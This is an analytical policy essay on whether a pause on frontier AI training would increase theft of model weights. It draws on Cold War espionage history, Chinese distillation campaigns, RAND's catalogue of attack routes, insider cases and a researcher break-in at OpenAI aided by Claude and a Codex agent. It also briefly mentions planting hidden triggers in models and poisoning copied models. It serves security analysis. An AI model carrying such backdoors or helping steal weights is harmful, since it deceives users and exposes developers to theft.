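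Lohn also gives reasons for China to hold back. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China wants its models used as widely as possible. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, the commission that heard his testimony, says users had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. Chan agrees that Chinese policymakers care most about efficiency, adoption, robots and making their own chips. A stolen American model would do little for these aims, because China could not publish it or sell access to it without revealing the theft.

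China's government also distrusts foreign technology. Lohn notes that it blocks American AI services and that, by April, China had bought none of the American AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. The government may fear that a foreign model carries its designers' worldview or hidden triggers. This fear has some basis. Lohn cites research showing that 250 documents are enough to plant a trigger in a model, and mentions leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

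The formula should include a discount for this distrust, large for military planning but much smaller for hacking. An engineer can test whether a software flaw identified by a model is real, and checking a false one only wastes time. So this distrust matters least for hacking, the use that Lohn thinks is giving China a new reason to steal.

Both witnesses were describing China in April 2026, when it had not agreed to any pause. A Chinese government that signed one would probably believe that frontier AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. That belief might make it comply, but would also make the best existing models seem more valuable. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency partly to its shortage of chips and money, so it may not reflect a lack of interest in frontier models.

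### Do states already have reason enough?

The best argument against this is that states already have ample reason to steal weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nation-states among the actors that closed models attract. A spy agency that is already doing everything it can to get the weights will not do more because they have become seven times as valuable.

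That may be true of some agencies, but Lohn's testimony suggests that China had not reached that point by April. If its reasons to steal had been limited until recently, they could still grow. China also gets part of what it wants through distillation and smuggled chips, which are less risky than breaking into a leading AI company. As long as those routes stay open, it has less need to use its best spies to steal weights.

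A mutual pause could make a state willing to risk more to steal model weights, even if it was already trying. An intelligence agency has a limited number of skilled hackers, secret software flaws and well-placed agents, and it can lose any of them by using them. Losing an agent inside an AI company may not be worthwhile for a model that China will match in seven months, but it looks much more worthwhile for a model that will stay at the frontier for two years.

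But nobody has measured how a state's efforts to steal a model respond to its value, and a sevenfold rise in value could produce a much smaller rise in attempts. The argument that states already have enough reason to steal is most convincing for pauses that don't bind the thief, where the example shows little or no increase in the weights' value. It is weakest for a long mutual pause, which removes the other ways to catch up.

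### Criminals

Criminal groups never trained frontier models themselves, but a ban on training deprives them of future open-weight releases. A gang that wants today's best hacking model can normally wait a few months and download something similar. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that wait at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven.

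If the pause bound the Chinese developers that make most of the leading open-weight models, criminals would have to wait at least as long as the pause for a free model as good as a stolen one. A gang would then gain far more from a stolen model than before, for the same reason as a small state. If Chinese developers kept training and publishing models, the pause would change little for criminals. The supply of free models may shrink with or without a pause, since Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private.

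Even a much larger gain may not make stealing weights worthwhile for criminals. Most fraud does not need a frontier model, because older ones can already write a convincing message in almost any language. Criminals can also misuse ordinary commercial services. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported Anthropic's warning that AI was enabling cybercrime, at a time when the company's best models were several generations older than today's. Chan expects some attackers to use American and Chinese models together, spreading their requests across several providers to avoid detection.

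Hacking is a better reason to want a stolen model, because open-weight models are further behind closed ones at hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June 2026. It was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

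But the free models are good enough to do a lot of damage, and they are cheap to run. UK AISI tested several models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude. Safeguards did little to hinder the open-weight models. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it.

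Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the next version, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. By comparison, renting enough chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3 costs about $760,000 a year. A gang would have to earn that back from victims it could not have reached with a free model. There may be few such victims, since Lohn says most major past intrusions came from basic lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data.

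More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell AI for cyber defence and gain from the alarm, but the results with GLM support the warning. Criminals don't have to steal any weights to carry out such attacks.

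During a long pause, a model stolen for hacking would also lose some of its value, to states as well as criminals, as defenders used the same model. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to Anthropic. A thief with the same model would be searching software its owner had already searched. The loss of value would take time, because, as Lohn points out, organisations can be slow to install fixes and some can't easily shut their systems down to do it.

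A gang that could not run the model could still extort the company by threatening to publish the weights unless it paid. During a pause the company would have more to lose, because it could not replace the model with a better one. Paying would not make the company safe, because it would have to trust the gang not to come back for more. Barnett argues that nobody can reliably verify that every copy of a model has been deleted.

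A mutual pause would probably affect criminals most by changing the resale market for stolen weights. Banerjee assumes that the only buyers would be countries in the race to build human-level AI. Those countries would be willing to pay more if they could no longer train models, so a gang could charge more. A government might prefer buying to stealing, since it could deny any part in the break-in. But it would want to test the model first, and it would have no way to know whether the gang had also sold the weights to somebody else.

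## What have states done when they could not build a technology themselves?

If a pause makes frontier weights more valuable to states that have stopped training, those states will probably try harder to steal them. No pause has tested this prediction. But several states have wanted a technology they could not yet build or that rivals refused to sell them, and archives and defectors have since revealed what some of them did.

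### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists on the Manhattan Project (the wartime American bomb programme), had separately given Moscow the design. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's workforce, but they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium.

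The design helped the Soviet Union cope with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, after the Western allies had taken control of the world's supply. Making enough enriched uranium for the simplest kind of bomb would have been slow and expensive with the poorer ore that was left, but Soviet engineers could use that ore to produce plutonium, which the design required. A compute cap has a similar weakness, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

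Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway estimates two to three years, because Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb soon afterwards without help. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether the spies saved any time. The Soviet scientists feared that the material was American disinformation, and had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed, so they laboriously checked everything. Gordin accepts that the material greatly reduced their uncertainty.

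The evidence for the theft is excellent. American codebreakers read Soviet cables about it, Fuchs confessed, and a former KGB officer later copied out records from the agency's archive. Estimates of the time saved are judgements, because nobody knows how long the Soviet programme would have taken without the spies. The spying probably saved some time, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

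Those two years may have affected the Korean War. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to one in 1950. Some historians think he agreed partly because he expected his new bomb to keep the Americans out. The spying may also have damaged the first attempt to put atomic weapons under international control. In 1946, while governments were discussing the idea, the public learned that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed secrets to Moscow.

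### Soviet theft under the Western embargo

Soon after the Second World War, the United States and its allies stopped selling weapons technology to the communist bloc. They later extended the embargo to many civilian goods with military uses, including powerful computers. Weiss, who worked on technology exports at the US National Security Council, describes how the Soviet Union responded in *The Farewell Dossier*. He says the Soviets were more than ten years behind the West in computers.

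The Soviet Union wanted Western science and technology whether or not it could buy them, and in 1970 it set up a new KGB unit, Directorate T, to collect them through a network of officers abroad called Line X. The easing of relations in the 1970s gave Soviet spies better access. About a third of one Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 people were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a Soviet guest at Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In 1974, President Nixon approved rules that kept the most powerful computers under embargo. Weiss thinks the Soviets could then catch up only through their own engineers or Line X.

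Western governments had little direct evidence of the programme until 1981, when France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a source it called Farewell. Vetrov was a KGB colonel who evaluated the material Line X collected, and he had photographed 4,000 secret documents. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and showed that the network had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for. The technology it obtained included radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

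The documents also contained a list of what the Soviets still wanted. In January 1982, Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply some of these items in versions that would look genuine but fail later. He says that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He reasoned that the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would start to distrust everything they had stolen.

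The theft is much better documented than the sabotage. Vetrov's documents were the KGB's own records of what it had collected. Weiss's account of the sabotage describes the results of his own idea. He calls it a great success and says the Soviets never detected it, which would make his account hard to check.

Despite all this theft, the Soviet Union did not catch up with the West. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics, a gap no smaller than the one Weiss gives for the early 1970s. The gap might have been wider without Line X, but there is no way to tell from the Soviet case by how much.

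### What theft was worth to East Germany

Economists can estimate how much industrial espionage helped East Germany because a database of its spies' reports survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) matched these reports to the performance of the industries that could have used them. It concluded that, without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If the actual ratio was 30%, for example, it would have been 26% without the spying.

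An earlier version of the study, a working paper by Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes a database of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, received from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators had tagged each piece with keywords, and the economists used these to sort about 150,000 pieces into 16 industries. About two-thirds of those pieces concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

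Their measure of an industry's performance is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of its output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In outline, they estimated this relation for each industry:

*change in the log of (West German TFP ÷ East German TFP) = β × information received earlier + controls*

A negative β means that the gap tends to shrink after more stolen information arrives. The controls include the initial gap and each country's own research, measured by patent applications. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information (roughly the difference between an average flow and a large one) reduced the log gap by 6.9 percentage points.

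Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. One test used only the information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and another used the sudden loss of certain informants. Both gave somewhat larger effects. They also found that the stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany had it.

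It therefore seems clear that espionage narrowed the East-West productivity gap, but not by how much. The 2017 working paper estimates that the average gap, which was 189% in 1989, would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. That would lower the East-to-West productivity ratio by 2% or 3%, compared with 13.3% in the published study. The working paper finds a much larger effect in electronics, where the gap would have been 562% instead of 416%. The estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation, and productivity is hard to measure in a planned economy with artificial prices.

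Both versions find that a few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and that the benefit was greatest in industries closest to the West German frontier. These findings suggest that stolen model weights would be especially useful, because a single file would contain nearly everything the thief wanted and the state that most worries American officials is only months behind.

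Espionage also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research, since industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson says in an article quoted by OODA Loop. The historian Kristie Macrakis calls the Stasi's technology programme a failure in the end, because the secrecy that theft required was bad for science. East German engineers had copied more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, but they later struggled with the 1-megabit memory chip. The head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena ordered documents and samples of the chip from the Stasi in November 1986. Informants delivered several in 1988, but East Germany never mass-produced the chip.

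East Germany gave up some of its own research by relying on theft. A state that obeys a training cap during a mutual pause would have less to lose this way, because it has already given up most of the research that a stolen model would replace.

The Stasi's records also give a rough idea of how theft responds to an embargo. The number of pieces of information it received each year fell during most of the 1970s, to 6,740 in 1979. Although the Stasi was already working hard to steal technology, the number then more than doubled, to 15,658 in 1988, while the West tightened its export controls, especially after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. The embargo can't explain all of the increase. East Germany had decided in the 1970s to become a leader in computing, and the 1979 figure may be unusually low because an officer from the Stasi's technology branch defected that January and exposed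 some of its informants.

### Distillation under chip controls

China is in a similar position today. The United States restricts its access to advanced AI chips, and Chinese developers have responded partly by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it for training (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

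American companies report much larger operations. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

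That comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If each one yielded 2,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 58 billion tokens. Developers use trillions to train a large model from scratch, but 58 billion is plenty for teaching an existing model to write code or use tools, the skills that Anthropic says the earlier campaigns targeted.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA (the main US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on these campaigns. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the well-known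 $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data.

The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. SecureWorld adds that the advisory gives no direct evidence of state coordination and is part of a wider policy push by the US administration.

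At talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete promises. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The defence is partly right. American companies distil their own models all the time, and Lohn told the US commission that three potentially relevant American laws may not prohibit distilling someone else's model. But creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade a ban on Chinese customers is not standard practice.

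Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped China catch up. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic, which has an interest in making distillation sound important, says only that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part". In April, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that distilled models "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a model trained on another's answers may do well on tests that resemble those answers but worse on unfamiliar work.

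A crackdown on distillation could help settle the matter. Ahmed reported in November that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. If they do, that would support the US official's view, but not conclusively, because Washington is also tightening its chip controls, which could contribute to the lag.

Some of this repeats the Cold War. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Meyersson says much the same of East Germany. The September advisory recommends a milder version of Weiss's scheme, with American companies giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. Ordinary customers who send many questions could get worse answers too.

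Distillation would be much less useful in a mutual pause, so China's apparent restraint in not stealing weights under the chip controls is weak evidence of what it would do then.

### When both sides agree to a ban

The Soviet Union and East Germany had not agreed to the embargo they were evading. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a state behaved after signing a ban that also applied to its rivals.

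The Soviet Union was one of the main sponsors of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. By the time the convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

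In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union broke this ban mainly by doing the work itself. Its scientists could learn much of the biology they needed from published Western research, and there was no newer American weapon to steal, because the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. The work was also easy to hide, because the convention has no inspections and the equipment that grows bacteria for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine.

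During a pause on AI training, inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a large secret training run but little chance of catching someone copying a model's weights. The best models would still exist, so a government inclined to cheat would have good reason to steal one instead of secretly training its own.

Libya bought nuclear weapons technology even though it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to make nuclear weapons. Its supplier was the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who in the 1970s took uranium centrifuge designs from the company in the Netherlands where he worked and used them to build up Pakistan's nuclear programme. The network later sold Libya centrifuge technology, and Libya also bought a bomb design. In 2003, American and British intelligence tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts, and Libya gave up the programme that December, having got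 very few centrifuges running. A buyer of stolen model weights would not need a shipment of parts, which can be tracked, or engineers who can get centrifuges running.

Negotiators could ban the theft of model weights as well as training. Lohn recalls that when Barack Obama met Xi Jinping in 2015, there was hope that China might stop using cyberespionage for commercial gain. He now hears much less optimism about that. A promise not to steal is hard to enforce because the victim has to notice the theft and then convince others of who was responsible.

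The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a huge illegal programme for more than a decade while nobody was allowed to check. Most members have kept to the convention, as far as anyone knows, so the Soviet case isn't evidence that governments generally cheat on bans. The Soviet Union seems to have cheated partly because it believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections of data centres would reduce that fear in a mutual pause.

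### From blueprints to weights

In each Cold War case, the thief had to turn stolen information into a physical product. The Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use the plutonium design, and East Germany needed a modern chip industry. Lohn gives the current example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which would be difficult to build even with stolen designs. Keeping them running takes decades of experience that exists mostly in engineers' heads.

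Stolen weights are ready to use, so we can't reliably estimate their value from the two or three years that Holloway thinks the Soviets saved or from East Germany's productivity gains. But engineers could also learn from the Cold War thefts how to make the next product, and they would learn this less directly from weights.

Lohn expects even the engineers' experience to become easier to steal. As companies give more work to AI agents, they write down knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and a hacker can copy it. An AI company that has automated much of its own research may have written down more of this knowledge than anyone else.

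The historical cases are also a biased sample. They include only exposed thefts, and states that were cut off from a technology but decided not to steal it left no comparable records. These cases can show that theft is a common response to being behind, but not what share of states choose it.

These cases show how long a theft or a secret program can go undetected. Fuchs began passing information to Moscow in 1941, and codebreakers identified him in 1949. Line X operated for 11 years before Vetrov exposed it, and Biopreparat for about 15 before Pasechnik defected. Judging by these cases, a state could steal a model at the start of a two-year pause and use it until the end without anyone finding out. Distillation has been much easier to catch. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, because the queries went to Anthropic's own servers.

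## How could hackers, spies or insiders take the weights?

Someone stealing model weights has to reach a server that holds the file, get around the controls on who can read it, and move a terabyte or more out of the owner's network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the fullest public account of how this might be done, draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and lists 38 routes of attack. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real systems. Most of the rest are new kinds of attack that most of the experts who commented expected to see, and a few are attacks that several experts said states had used in secret.

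RAND groups the 38 routes into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines by exploiting software flaws, including zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about)
- using real login details that the attacker has guessed, found or tricked out of an employee
- breaking the system that decides who may see what
- going round that system, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights
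- attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting machine-learning software or working out the weights from the model's answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or picking up signals that leak from hardware
- physical access, from planted devices to an armed break-in
- suppliers, whose equipment, code or staff have a way into the company
- people, through bribery, extortion or an agent who applies for a job

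RAND also lists distillation among the AI attacks.

Algorithmic secrets are easier to take than weights. Many employees need to know a model's design, and an engineer can memorise it. A trillion weights are too many to memorise, so a thief has to copy several terabytes of data, and the owner may notice the transfer.

### Which attackers could use which routes

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND generally introduces a protection against an attack route at the lowest class that could realistically use that route. The last column here is inferred from those protections, so it is only a rough guide.

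| Class | Who is in it | Routes that become realistic |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Out-of-date software, weak passwords |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Deceptive emails, stolen logins, stray copies of the weights |
| OC3 | Major criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Inside access, zero-days, planted devices, weak suppliers |
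| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | Eavesdropping equipment, signals that leak from hardware, insecure hardware |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Methods developed for a single target |

RAND judged eight of the 38 routes probably beyond OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Most of the routes therefore seem open to attackers far less capable than a leading state. Physical attacks, for instance, can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

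These judgements assume that the target is an average technology company with ordinary protection, so a company that had invested more in security would be harder to attack. They also describe the chance that a single operation gets the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance that it obtains them. But an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

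The 32 experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and recruited staff, and about what the strongest states can do. The disagreement about the strongest states matters because a mutual pause gives those states the most additional reason to steal. The experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk, although only two of them specialised in insider threats.

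Many of the national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, though outsiders can't check this.

### Why a state can combine routes

RAND stresses that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect a company against the others. A company that is very good at stopping hackers can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. A criminal gang tends to be good at one or two kinds of attack, while a large state has hackers, spies, engineers and legal power over the companies on its territory, and can try one where another has failed. For example, if its hackers can't tell where the weights are stored, a recruited employee might know.

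The best-known example of a combined operation is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it. Stuxnet used four zero-days, carried digital signatures stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, and spread through Iranian firms that supplied the nuclear programme. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, but in 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had provided information about the site and helped to get the software in.

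Stuxnet shows how much effort a state will put into a single target when it cares enough. Stealing weights is a different task, because the thief has to get a very large file out rather than a small program into the plant, as Stuxnet's makers did.

States can also spread their costs across many operations. RAND points out that once a state has built its tools and networks, another operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures are old and are little guide to how many people now target AI companies, but a shortage of staff is unlikely to hold a large state back.

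A state can steal weights most easily on its own soil. RAND assumes in most of its analysis that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, but it warns that companies will find them much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. The same would presumably apply to an American company that kept its weights in a data centre abroad, since the host government could send people into the building.

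### Break-ins at AI companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The stolen conversations may well have contained algorithmic secrets, but the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. OpenAI's executives told their employees about the breach, but the public did not learn of it until July 2024.

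In May 2026, attackers who had planted malicious code in widely used programming tools breached two OpenAI employees' devices. They accessed some of the company's private code and stole a small number of login credentials, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. OpenAI said its investigators found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its core intellectual property, which presumably includes the weights. The attack targeted software developers in general, so OpenAI may not have been a deliberate target.

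Outsiders have also used an unreleased model without permission. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through an outside supplier's systems. The group could query the model but did not take its weights. Anthropic could end this kind of access by closing the accounts.

The most thoroughly described break-in is by Hacktron AI, the security firm that used Claude to get into OpenAI. Hacktron published its account in September 2026. The operation began on July 23, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), though Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) puts the start a month earlier. Three researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software. A flaw in that software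 gave them control of the forum's server. A flaw in OpenAI's own sign-in system then let them into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, some of whom worked for OpenAI.

One employee had connected an account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code. The researchers told the agent to propose a harmless change to that code, which proved they had access, and then stopped. They reached the code less than 72 hours after they started investigating the first flaw, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after they reported it.

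Hacktron gained access to code but did not read it, and no code or weights were stolen. According to Deutscher, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", so a hostile intruder could have stolen a great deal. Hacktron didn't try to reach the weights, so it is unknown whether an intruder could have. The same employee accounts could also have given an intruder access to email and internal messages, and the intruder could have searched it all for clues to where the weights were and who could read them.

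The attack also shows that a small group can combine several routes. Hacktron got in through a supplier's software, exploited a flaw that had had a fix for about a year, and then used a real employee's permissions. An AI agent with access to an employee's work gives intruders another way to use that employee's permissions. The three researchers also had help from AI. An older Claude model could not build a reliable attack on the forum, but a new one did it overnight.

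OpenAI paid them $6,500. A state would presumably have paid far more for the same access, and a less honest group could have tried to sell it to one.

### Weights that have leaked

People have already leaked the weights of leading models without breaking into a company. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a public download link for the weights on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of his company's older models and said that an over-enthusiastic employee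 of a customer with early access had leaked it.

The Meta and Mistral leaks both probably started with someone who had permission to hold the weights, so they are consistent with the absence of any confirmed theft by hackers. They are weak evidence about the danger to today's closed models, since Meta had sent its weights to many outsiders and Mistral's customer had its own copy. A company that keeps its weights on a few servers under its own control has fewer people to worry about, although each leak probably took only one person.

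### Insiders who took secrets

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, Ding copied thousands of pages from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running models. Ding was not accused of taking any weights.

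While he still worked for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He also applied to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he would help China to have computing infrastructure that matched the international level. Google started to uncover the copying in December 2023, well over a year after it began. Copying several terabytes would probably have attracted attention sooner, but one engineer with ordinary access had copied secrets for almost a year from one of the world's most experienced security companies.

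Other cases look more like ordinary job changes. Xiaolang Zhang, who had worked on Apple's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before leaving for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models. xAI also alleged that he had sold about $7 million of its shares shortly before. If these allegations are true, Li took the files even though he had just become rich.

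Like the Cold War cases, these include only thefts that were discovered. They also involve people who planned to use the stolen material in their next job. An insider who sold weights to a state and stayed in the same job would be harder to notice.

States may also try to get their own people hired. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that applicants using false identities had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also said that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents, but Anthropic reported the applications under false identities as something that had already happened. Some of these applicants may have wanted only a salary. North Korea, for example,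 has placed many remote workers in Western companies under false names, largely to earn money for the government.

Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the American military. A listening device can pick up algorithmic secrets, since people talk about them, but not weights. Someone who stalks employees may be looking for a person to recruit or threaten.

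### What a pause would do to insiders' motives

An insider might take weights because they want money, are loyal to a state or afraid of it, have a grievance, or believe the model should be public. Real cases often involve several of these motives. Ding, for example, wanted to run a company and also offered to help China.

A mutual pause makes weights more valuable to states that can't train their own, so those states could offer employees larger bribes. Employees might also be poorer, because much of their pay is in shares. A pause could cut share prices sharply, since investors value AI companies partly for models they have yet to build. However, the companies would still sell access to existing models and would save the cost of training new ones.

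Shares also give employees a reason to protect the company. Suppose an employee with $10 million of shares would lose them all if caught stealing the weights, and thinks the chance of being caught is 20%. The expected loss is $2 million, or $1 million if a pause halved the share price. That $1 million difference is small compared with the $100 million that Banerjee guesses a country might pay for the weights, and most people would probably fear prison more than losing their shares. A fall in the share price would matter more for employees who had borrowed against their shares or bought expensive houses. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, said he did it because he was in debt.

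**Loyalty and coercion.** During a pause, a foreign state would have more reason to call on any employees already loyal to it, and it could also put more pressure on employees with relatives in its territory. Many researchers at American AI companies were born in China, and presumably almost none of them have had anything to do with its intelligence services. A company that treated them all as suspects might create the grievances it was trying to guard against.

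**Grievance.** Layoffs are the most obvious way for a pause to create disgruntled employees. People who design and carry out large training runs would not have much to do, though those who run models, build products or study safety still would. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict much of the training staff's research. Many of the training staff know the most valuable algorithmic secrets, and some can probably read the weights.

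If only one group of countries paused, these people could look for work in a country that hadn't, and take what they knew with them. In a nearly worldwide pause, they would have few legal employers for their skills. They might leave the field quietly, but they could also be easier for a hidden programme to recruit.

South Africa built six atomic bombs and dismantled them around 1990. In 1994, a group of workers dismissed from the programme reportedly threatened to reveal its secrets unless they were paid. This is a single, briefly documented episode, and it followed the complete end of a programme, whereas an AI company would keep operating during a pause. But it shows that people who would not have sold secrets while employed may consider it after losing their jobs.

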